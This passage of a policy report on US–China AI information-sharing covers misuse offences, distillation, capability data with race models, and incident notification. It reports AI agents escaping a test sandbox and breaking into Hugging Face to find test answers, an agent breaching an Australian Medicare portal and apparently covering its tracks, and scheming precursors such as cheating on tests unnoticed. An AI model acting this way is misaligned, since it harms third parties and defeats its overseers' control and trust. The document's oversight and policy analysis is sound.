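An agreement on AI misuse can avoid much of this dispute by covering only a fixed list of offences. A reasonable list would include breaking into or disrupting computers, fraud, extortion, child sexual abuse material, and attempts to make biological or chemical weapons. It would leave out offences that consist only of what someone says or publishes about politics, religion or history. Most states would need few new laws for the computer crimes, because 134 states had criminal law largely in line with the Budapest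 Convention by December 2025, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

Even a short list needs precise definitions. When Azerbaijan signed the UN treaty, it declared that illegal access would be a crime only if the offender breached security measures to obtain data or had some other dishonest intent. Qatar rejected three articles, including those on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images shared without consent, because it considers them contrary to Islamic law, its own legislation and its values. The Dutch Treaty Database records both reservations. An agreement could require that the conduct be a crime in both the sending and the receiving state. States would then not have to help with offences their own law doesn't recognise, but some victims would be left without help.

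A closed list also can't stop false accusations, because a government that wants a dissident's chat records can accuse the dissident of hacking, which would be on any list. The second protection is therefore to remove personal data wherever the recipient can do without it. Patterns and assessments rarely need names, but someone also has to check quoted prompts for personal details, because people tell chatbots about their employers, illnesses and friends. Personal data is harder to remove from indicators, since an internet address may lead to one household. The address of a server that sends out scam messages can go to many states quickly. Account records and names should be shared only case by case, after a court or another independent body in the sending state has reviewed the request.

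This makes the exchange slower and less useful for catching people. That is worth accepting when the other government jails its critics, but two states with independent courts and a long record of police cooperation could agree on something faster. According to the Council of Europe, states that send information under Article 26 already sometimes forbid recipients to use it in proceedings that violate fundamental rights. Senders can rarely see whether the recipient obeys, but they can ask for a report on how it used the information and stop sending more if the report is unsatisfactory.

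### Criminals who work for a state

The assumption that criminals harm both sides fails when one of the governments employs or tolerates them. A report about a hacking group could then reach the government protecting it, which would learn which accounts the other side had discovered. Qi acknowledges that state and non-state activity overlap, and the American participant Michael O'Hanlon doubts that information sharing will do enough unless the major powers act with a shared purpose.

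A sender can limit the damage in several ways. Before sharing, it can close the accounts, preserve the evidence and warn the victims, so that the group gains less from a tip-off. It can share the pattern of the attack but withhold the suspects' names. It can also start with crimes that hurt the partner too, such as fraud against the partner's citizens. These measures require an agreement that lets each state withhold particular cases, but that freedom also lets a state withhold too much. Requiring states to report how many cases they withhold, without details, would at least show a partner when the other state was sharing little.

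Reports can also be useful when the partner does nothing. A government that has received ten detailed warnings about the same group cannot plausibly claim ignorance, which gives the sender a firmer basis for sanctions or for a complaint to other states.

### Whether copying a model counts as misuse

The hardest question of scope between the US and China concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The NSA, CISA and FBI, the American agencies behind September's accusation, accept that the technique is legitimate. But their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that the six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, used it to extract restricted abilities from American models,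 evaded geographic restrictions and broke the American companies' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. The practice extends beyond China. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

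Alibaba is a non-state actor, so a clause on "misuse by non-state actors" would cover these complaints if Washington read it broadly. Beijing would then be promising to help investigate its own leading AI companies. Distillation is also a less promising place to start than other criminal misuse, because Washington believes it is losing from distillation while Chinese industry gains. China's proposed protocol to the UN treaty includes intellectual property offences, but the two governments would still have to agree on whether a model's answers are property and whether copying them is a crime.

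A US–China agreement should therefore explicitly exclude distillation. It could state that breaking a company's terms of use is not in itself criminal misuse, and that the parties take no position on whether distillation is lawful. If someone used stolen payment cards to open the accounts, the card theft would still be on the list. The American agencies also want to share information about distillation with allied nations. They can do that in a separate arrangement, without making China's consent a condition for exchanging information about fraud.

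## Data on the capabilities of civil AI

States have more reason to withhold data on civil AI capabilities than reports about scammers, whom both governments want to stop. Capability data shows what the non-military AI systems of a state's own industry can do, or soon will. A rival can use it to prepare for a danger, but also to work out how far ahead or behind it is.

### What states could exchange

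The category covers five kinds of data:

- Scores on general tests, such as programming or mathematics. They help a government judge which jobs and services a model will affect, and they also rank the developers.
- Results on dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. A partner can use them to decide which defenses to strengthen first.
- Forecasts of what models will do in six months or a year. They give the longest warning and are the least certain. If a government can see inside its laboratories, its forecast also hints at what they have already built.
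- Computing power, meaning how many advanced chips a country has and how it uses them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American total at roughly 16 times China's. Chips limit what a country can train next, so detailed figures reveal its prospects as well as its present position.
- Release plans, including whether the developer will publish the weights. A week's notice gives a partner's cyber agency time to prepare, but it also helps a competitor time its own launch.

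### What "civil" means

"Civil" describes how an AI system is used, since the same model can summarize court filings for a law firm and intercepted messages for an army. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) is a translation of a report on the dangers of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Part of the report's evidence on military potential is that leading Chinese models scored about 50 to 56% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming. According to the report, such models can support intelligence analysis and operational planning, although energy use and delays had kept armed forces from using them widely. The Chinese editors warned readers that the report was American conjecture and not objective fact. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models with an annex on the Chinese military's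 Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

The exclusion for military systems should not cover test results for any version of a system that civilians use or will be able to use. The agreement would then include results on hacking and biology, which have military value but are also the data that other governments most need.

### A race in which knowledge adds danger

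If rivals exchange this data, each learns roughly how its capabilities compare with the others'. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model to find out whether this knowledge makes a race to develop AI safer.

Each team in the race has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

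A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Because precautions can set a team back by at most one point, capability matters more when µ is large. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

If two bitter rivals (e = 1, µ = 2) know neither their own capability nor each other's, neither cuts safety and there is no disaster. A team that takes full precautions could cut its safety by a small amount and raise its chance of winning by half that amount. But the cut would also make a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, and this loss cancels out the gain.

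Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. Its best safety level is its capability divided by 1 + e, which here is half its capability. Weak teams take the most risk because they expect to be behind. The chance of disaster, averaged over all possible pairs, is 33%.

When both teams know each other's capabilities, the gap in capability determines the risk of disaster. Suppose the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the other team could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.7, and it would rather take that risk than let its enemy win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the other team. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If each team had known only its own capability, the leader would have chosen 0.9 and the chance would have been 10%.

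Knowing each other's capabilities reduces risk when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1.4 and 0.2, the weaker team can't win even if it drops every precaution, so a leader who knows this can choose full safety and still win. A leader who doesn't know it chooses a safety level of 0.7 and runs a 30% risk. Over all pairs, though, this knowledge adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones, and the average risk rises to 42%.

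The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for three cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the second case, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above two thirds, but a team that knows it leads by half a point can take every precaution. With five very hostile teams, the race is dangerous whatever they know, so secrecy does very little to make it safer.

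### When openness makes the race safer

The first model assumes that the highest score always wins. Real research also involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds to the model. A state's chance of winning becomes 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the results match those of the first model.

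At low values of m, a state gains little by skimping on safety, even if it knows its rival is close behind, so both states quickly restore their precautions. A state that can't see its rival's capabilities adjusts less, and a weak one keeps skimping because it expects to be behind. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer up to about m = 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. Ignorance of all capabilities, including one's own, is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but any government with an AI industry knows something about its own capabilities.

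Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end or when the next step only improves on an existing system. An exchange that is safe to begin now could therefore become dangerous later if both governments come to believe that the next model will decide who wins the race.

Two Cold War cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US built missiles fast. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Honest Soviet figures might have prevented the buildup. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the Americans that a rival was close, and they gave their delayed satellite program new priority.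 These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

Both models also assume that states learn the truth about each other and can't make agreements. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the risk too, it rises in all three information settings. This version is closer to a world where American and Chinese companies both release models.

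The case for openness is stronger if rivals can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment, and they think their results might also apply to the US and China. Each firm can develop AI no faster than safety research allows as long as its rival does the same, and threaten to race if the rival breaks away. If firms hide their newest models until release, one can build a lead before the other notices. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, restraint can last only if this delay is short enough. Whatever the delay, the firms race if the risk is low and can sustain restraint if it is high. An agreement to slow AI development may therefore require prompt disclosure of unreleased models, while an agreement only to warn of dangers can work with less disclosure.

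People may not behave like the players in these models. In the related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, while their measured attitude to risk did not significantly predict it. Unsafe choices persisted even when participants stood to lose a lot themselves. The participants were playing a game, not running a government, but the result is a reason to doubt that a state will relax once it learns it is well behind.

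Data showing that a state is ahead may not reassure it either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had put Chinese models behind American ones all year, yet people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. If better data doesn't change what officials fear, it won't calm lopsided races as the theory predicts.

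### Testing a rival's model without asking

Rival states already know a good deal about each other's released models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so an American institute can download one and test it for as long as it likes. Chinese testers have a harder time with the leading American models, because the developers mostly sell access and can close a tester's account. The US can therefore learn more about Chinese models without an agreement than China can about American ones, which affects what each would concede to get an agreement.

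CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for hacking ability. They published their results a week after the model's launch and before the planned release of its weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

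One test gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

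The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The network had no active defenders, so real companies would be harder targets. The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

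A government that tests a rival's model also decides whether to publish the results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results "languish[ed] internally". The US has used other results to promote American AI. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Beijing has little reason to treat such a report as neutral.

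There seems to be no official Chinese reply to CAISI's findings. The closest is a state newspaper article, Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), which doesn't mention them. Each side can find measures that suit it, and the article uses two that suit China. It cites a Stanford index that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in the Arena ratings in March. It also compares the price of a million tokens (fragments of words) of output, which was $3.96 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

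Public rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 points when it came out in October, as kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. By late November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, the same model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives that score and an estimate that Chinese models could now be as much as nine months behind, while 80,000 Hours estimates the gap at six and a half months.

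Even a careful test of an open-weight model can understate the capabilities of its developer's best model. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro it prepared for open release. That version solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own hacking test, while the original solved 90.5%, kv.by reports. A foreign institute that downloaded the weights could test only the weaker version. Open weights could also become scarcer because China has required registration for exports of some AI technology, including open weights, since 16 October, according to Inc. Russia.

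States therefore gain little by promising each other scores for released models, which they can measure themselves. They can't do this for models that developers have built but not yet released.

### Reporting in zones before release

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose reporting on a model's dangerous capabilities by breaking each one down into precursors, simpler skills that the model must have first. Similarly, a burglar must be able to hold the tools before he can pick a lock, and pick a lock before he can empty a vault. The precursors form a series of zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that nobody should accept without adequate safeguards.

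The main example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. In the earliest zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. It can then reason about the people who oversee it, and later work out that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its aims. Further along, it can lie about its abilities during a test. Close to the red line, it can cheat on tests without anyone noticing.

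Developers would report each precursor to their national AI institute when internal tests first detect it, rather than waiting for the model's release. The institute would protect the report more strictly the closer the precursor was to the red line, and could classify it. It would also alert foreign institutes that can protect the information equally well. Pistillo and Stix suggest borrowing the "tearline" portion of intelligence reports, which gives the substance of a finding without its sources or methods. The British institute has already shared results from its tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart.

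The early warning this scheme gives depends on testers finding the precursors in the right order, and a model might acquire a late skill before anyone has noticed an early one. A model in the last zones for scheming may be able to hide its abilities, so the lack of a report is the weakest evidence of safety in those zones, where the danger is greatest. A full list of precursors can be as sensitive as a detailed test of the same ability. Allies could share the whole list, but rivals would do better to agree on broad zones and report only which one a model has reached.

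### Scores, bands and notices

A state can report a test result as a raw score, as a band or as a notice that a model has crossed a threshold. The 32-step attack shows how much each would have revealed in July 2026 if Washington and Beijing had exchanged results:

| Form of report | What each would have learned | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models 28.5 | Shows the size of the lead |
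| Band of eight steps | Kimi K3 was in the third band and the best American models in the fourth | A small change near a boundary looks large: at 16 steps, Kimi K3 would have been in the second band |
| Notice that a model has completed the attack at least once in ten attempts | Both countries had such a model | Says nothing about how reliably the model does it |

The notice reports that models in both countries can now break into a small, weakly defended network by themselves, which is the most important fact for defense. It omits the success rates: the strongest models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 in only one. In terms of the race models, both states learn about the danger but not how far one is ahead of the other.

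The dates of notices can still reveal which state crossed the threshold first and by how long, as when one reports in January and the other in July. Fixed reporting dates would hide only a lead shorter than the interval between them, so quarterly notices would not conceal a gap of six months. Longer intervals would hide more, but the warnings would come too late to be much use. The absence of a notice is informative too, since it means either that no model has crossed the threshold or that the state is concealing one. Rival states that want any warning have to accept that the notices will reveal something about who is ahead.

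The disadvantages of sharing are acceptable for a few capability thresholds where the harm could reach the other country, such as autonomous hacking, serious help with biological weapons and the ability to escape human control. The US and China could notify each other when an unreleased model crosses one of these thresholds, and again shortly before a developer publishes the weights of such a model. They could share full scores for released models, with the version of the test, because an outsider can obtain most of them anyway. Raw scores for unreleased models and detailed figures on computing power should stay among trusted allies, unless the two rivals agree to slow development and need this data to check each other's compliance.

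## Notice of serious AI incidents

When a model crosses a capability threshold, other governments usually have some time to prepare. If an AI agent has already broken into a foreign network, the government there may need an explanation within hours. The US and China have agreed to set up a channel for such cases, but each side also has to know when to use it. A clause on incidents has to settle six points:

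- the trigger, meaning the kind of event that requires a notice
- who decides whether such an event has happened
- when the notice is due
- what it must contain
- who receives it
- what both governments do next

### What counts as an incident

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definitions used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

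The World Internet Conference uses nearly the same definition in its November report. The definition lists injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights and property loss, but puts "such as" before the list, so governments could argue over what else belongs there. The report recommends sharing near misses, but its glossary has no separate term for them.

Both definitions depend on an event's effects, as does the one in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). This helps officials, who can recognize an injury or a blackout without understanding the model behind it. But neither the OECD's definition nor the World Internet Conference's sets a minimum amount of harm, so a chatbot that damages one person's property and an agent that shuts down a hospital both cause incidents. The OECD form has a separate severity scale with five levels,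 which are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A treaty could require notice of any event at or above one of these levels.

The form has 29 items, and seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and its developer are optional. Leaving them optional makes sense for a public database that accepts reports from anyone, but a government that suspects an attack needs those four facts first. Perset and colleagues expect some users of the form to make more items mandatory, and an agreement between states should do so.

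Neither definition lists unauthorized access to a computer as a harm in itself, which is a larger gap. If an agent enters a government system, reads some harmless files and leaves, the event may count as a hazard at most. A very similar event happened in Australia in 2026.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it applies to models in public use. Agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main break-in to 11 and 12 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach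 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realize how significant the agents' behavior was. In its statement of 21 July and later updates, OpenAI (2026) mentions informing Hugging Face, the owners of other affected services and the maker of some flawed software, but does not mention informing a government.

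Notice came much more slowly in the Australian case. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It then emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

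| | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–12 July | 19 June |
| Victim learns of it | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| Developer identifies the case | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Developer informs the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Authorities hear | Law enforcement, by 16 July | Prime minister's office, 19 September |
| Public learns who was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

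Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and said an inquiry would also examine why Australian security agencies had missed the break-in, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. The email said what the agent had reached and that OpenAI had found no sign of access to personal information. But the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September.

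In other cases, outsiders discovered the incident. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research firm, were the first to report that OpenAI agents had targeted several US government websites, including the Education Department's, according to The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*. As far as anyone knows, none of those attempts reached private data. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* reports that a third party also found that a Meta model had hacked a company during a test. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services.

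A notice duty that starts only when the developer's home government learns of a break-in would have done little in most of these cases. The agreement must also require each government to make its developers report, and it should let a victim's government ask questions before any developer has admitted responsibility. If Hugging Face's report to law enforcement had led officials to question every large developer on 16 July, OpenAI might have searched its records three days before its own alarm went off.

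### Ruling out a deliberate attack

These cases make it easier to answer LaRoche's question about how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no attack was under way. Suppose the Chinese state had run Hugging Face. Its security team would have seen hundreds of coordinated agents using stolen credentials and might have traced them to an American company, but it would have found little in its own records to suggest an accident.

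A foreign intelligence agency could easily have mistaken the agents' behavior for the work of a careful spy. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* describes findings by the security firm Asymmetric Security, which studied the agents' activity on Australian government and other public websites. The firm found that the agents had opened private accounts that concealed their searches and had created temporary email inboxes, but it could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate.

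To rule out an attack, the victim's government would have needed to know who ran the agents and what task they had been given. It would also have needed to know whether anyone had directed the break-in or knowingly let it continue, whether the agents still had access, and what they had taken. The victim can check some of this against its own records. If the sender says it stopped the agents at noon and describes their traffic, the victim can look for that traffic and see whether it ended then. The developer holds the evidence about the task, for example that the agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers and the one in Australia was looking for health statistics.

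A government that really was attacking could also blame a runaway agent. Requiring early notice would make that claim harder to fake, because a real attacker would lose its access if it alerted the victim before the victim had detected anything, with enough detail to shut the intruder out. The same notice sent after an accusation would be much weaker evidence that the intrusion was unintended. OpenAI's email to Australia was badly late, but it arrived before Services Australia knew of the break-in, and the deputy prime minister publicly accepted that the agent's action was unintended. Australia is an American ally, though, and Beijing would probably ask for more proof.

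### Few governments are ready to send or receive a notice

Services Australia has a round-the-clock security center, and the country has an AI institute, yet the warning still sat in an inbox. Many governments have weaker arrangements, as the World Internet Conference found in its assessment of 24 countries, which range from the US, China and Britain to Egypt and Ethiopia. Its researchers checked 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, grouped them under 22 indicators, and placed the country in one of five tiers for each indicator. They describe the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". They counted laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026, and enforcement, exercises and other actions that took place between January 2024 and that date.

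More governments monitor AI risks and take part in international bodies than have an established way to pass on warnings. Sixteen countries reached the top two tiers for monitoring AI risks, and 14 did so for taking part in international bodies and standards work. Six did so for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven for indicator 6.2, which covers cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises.

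The figure for incident reporting may be too pessimistic, because the researchers counted only rules and channels that explicitly mention AI. A country that requires companies to report every serious cyberattack could score badly, even though that requirement might well cover a break-in by an AI agent. The figure for cross-border notification may be too optimistic, because a country could meet all the criteria behind it without having any duty to warn other countries. Those criteria are membership of emergency response networks, information-sharing arrangements that cover AI, joint safety notices and multinational exercises.

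### The nuclear precedent

States accepted a duty to give notice of nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) applies when an accident at a reactor or another listed facility or activity releases radioactive material, or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another state.

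The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly supply the data it has on the following:

- the facility or activity involved
- the cause, if known or assumed, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the nature and quantity of the release
- the weather
- the results of environmental monitoring
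- protective measures outside the site
- how the release is likely to behave over time

The notifying state has to update this information as the emergency develops and promptly answer questions from affected states, as far as is reasonably practicable. Every party names a contact point that is always available, and the IAEA keeps a list of these contacts.

Much of this would suit AI incidents. The sender owes only the data "then available" to it, so it can't delay notice until an investigation is finished. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company disclosed slowly because it first had to understand an enormous volume of agent logs. A rule like the convention's would have required OpenAI to send a short notice in August and the details later. A continuously staffed contact point would also have avoided the delay in the Australian inbox.

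One weakness is that the state where the accident happens judges whether a release could matter to other states. Another is that the convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organizations, but wide membership has not stopped states from withholding notice.

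In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA shared the readings with its members in confidence on 13 October, but no institute or nuclear operator told it of an accident, according to WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* later compiled 1,100 measurements of the air and 200 of deposits on the ground. The measurements suggest a release from a nuclear reprocessing plant in Russia's southern Urals, possibly the Mayak complex. An international commission investigated, but ENSREG, a group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that no joint conclusion was possible. Safecast's *Honor among nuclear neighbors* called a later, much smaller release the third undeclared one in the region "in almost as many years".

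These failures don't show how often states comply, since timely notices attract little attention. Some of the accidents that went unreported may have been too small to require notice. Still, a government that wanted to hide an accident could evidently do so without admitting a breach, even when its neighbors could measure the effects.

### Where the comparison with radiation fails

In the ruthenium case, other countries knew that something had happened because they could measure the cloud, and from the measurements they could work out roughly where it came from. Software failures often leave nothing that a foreign government can measure. Australia did not learn of the break-in at its own portal for 84 days, and then only because OpenAI wrote to it. Even a victim that finds an intruder may be unable to trace the source, because the traffic may have passed through other people's computers.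 Researchers such as those at Transluce can detect some incidents from outside, as foreign radiation monitors do, but they can study only the traces that agents leave in public.

A government that conceals a nuclear accident therefore has a good chance of being found out, but an AI accident may stay hidden forever. Because an AI clause can't rely as heavily on the threat of embarrassment, it needs a legal duty on developers to report incidents and some way to check that they do.

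The deadline also has to work differently for AI incidents. A nuclear operator will normally know of a serious accident soon after it begins, but OpenAI found the Australian case by going back through old records. A deadline that ran from the break-in would have expired before anyone could meet it. The deadline should run from when the developer first has good reason to suspect a serious incident, not from when its government finishes confirming it.

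It can also be hard to tell which states an AI incident affects. A weather forecast can show where a radioactive cloud will go, but a fault in a widely used model can appear wherever people run it. Notice of such a fault may have to go to every party, while a break-in at one port mainly concerns the port's own country.

### One incident under two triggers

Whether and when a state must give notice of an incident depends heavily on the trigger an agreement sets. In a hypothetical case, a developer in State A is testing an agent when it escapes and enters a port's computers in State B. Under a narrow trigger, State A must give notice within 24 hours of confirming that an AI system has injured people or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure abroad. Under a wide trigger, notice is due within four hours of the developer's first suspicion that an agent has reached outside systems without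 permission.

| Hour | What happens | Narrow trigger | Wide trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the port's computers; nobody notices | No duty | No duty |
| 6 | The developer sees unexplained outside traffic and stops the test | No duty, as nobody knows of any harm | The four-hour clock starts |
| 9 | The port finds an intruder and shuts down its cranes as a precaution | State A still knows nothing of the port | The clock is running |
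| 10 | State B asks its allies who might be attacking | No explanation | Notice due: a test agent got out and stopped at hour 6, and its traffic looked like this |
| 20 | State B's ministers meet to discuss a response | They suspect an attack | They have had State A's account for ten hours |
| 30 | The developer traces the traffic to the port and tells State A | State A begins to assess the harm | State A sends an update that names the port |
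| 48 | State A confirms that the break-in led to the shutdown | The 24-hour clock starts | State A sends a fuller report |
| 72 | The port is working again | Notice due | No further duty |

State B waits up to 63 hours for an explanation under the narrow trigger and one hour under the wide one. Officials in State A could also spend a day arguing that the agent disrupted nothing because the port shut down its own cranes. If the agent had only copied files, the narrow trigger would not have required any notice. It would not have covered the Australian break-in, which was of this kind.

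The wide trigger also produces many false alarms. Suppose the developer has 40 such suspicions in a year. In 37 cases the agent had only read public web pages, and in three it had broken into a system abroad, once at the port and twice to copy files. The narrow trigger would produce one late notice and miss two break-ins, while the wide trigger would produce timely notices of all three along with 37 false alarms. With ten developers like this, State B would receive 400 notices a year, more than one a day, so its duty officers may not act on the one about the port until morning.

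Most of the false alarms come from agents that never got past any barrier. A better trigger would require a short alert when an agent appears to have bypassed a login or other access control in the other state, or in a place the developer can't yet identify, even if no harm has followed. An agent that entered the Medicare portal would trigger an alert, but one that only copied public data from a regulator's website would not. For AI failures that involve no break-in, such as a faulty model in hospital equipment, the trigger could remain serious harm or the clear danger of it.

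Under the European Union's warning system for radiological emergencies, a member state must send an alert when it intends to take measures to protect its own population. This is easier to establish than whether an accident might matter abroad. An equivalent rule for AI would require governments to warn others whenever they order emergency measures at home because of an AI failure. The European system also has a separate, voluntary message for smaller events. States could likewise put AI cases that are minor or ended long ago in a monthly list, so that the emergency contact hears only about those that may need action that day.

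The alert should identify the developer, say when the activity began and whether it has stopped, and describe the traffic well enough for the victim to recognize it. The agent's task, the data it took and the evidence that nobody directed the break-in can follow within days. The alert should go straight to a staffed desk in the receiving state, with a copy to the developer's own government, because each extra office it passes through can delay it.

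Developers will also want to know what the recipient of a notice may do with it. Albanese said that the Australian inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and a company that expects its notice to become evidence will consult its lawyers before sending anything. An agreement could bar prosecutors from using a notice sent promptly as proof of fault, but leave them free to investigate the break-in by other means. A company that waited 29 days to report a documented case would lose that protection.

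## Obtaining the information and checking it

A government can't warn another state about an incident it doesn't know about, and companies hold most of the information. Anyone negotiating an agreement therefore needs to know what domestic companies must tell the government and whether the government may share it with other states. The state that receives the information then has to decide whether to believe it.

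### Voluntary testing

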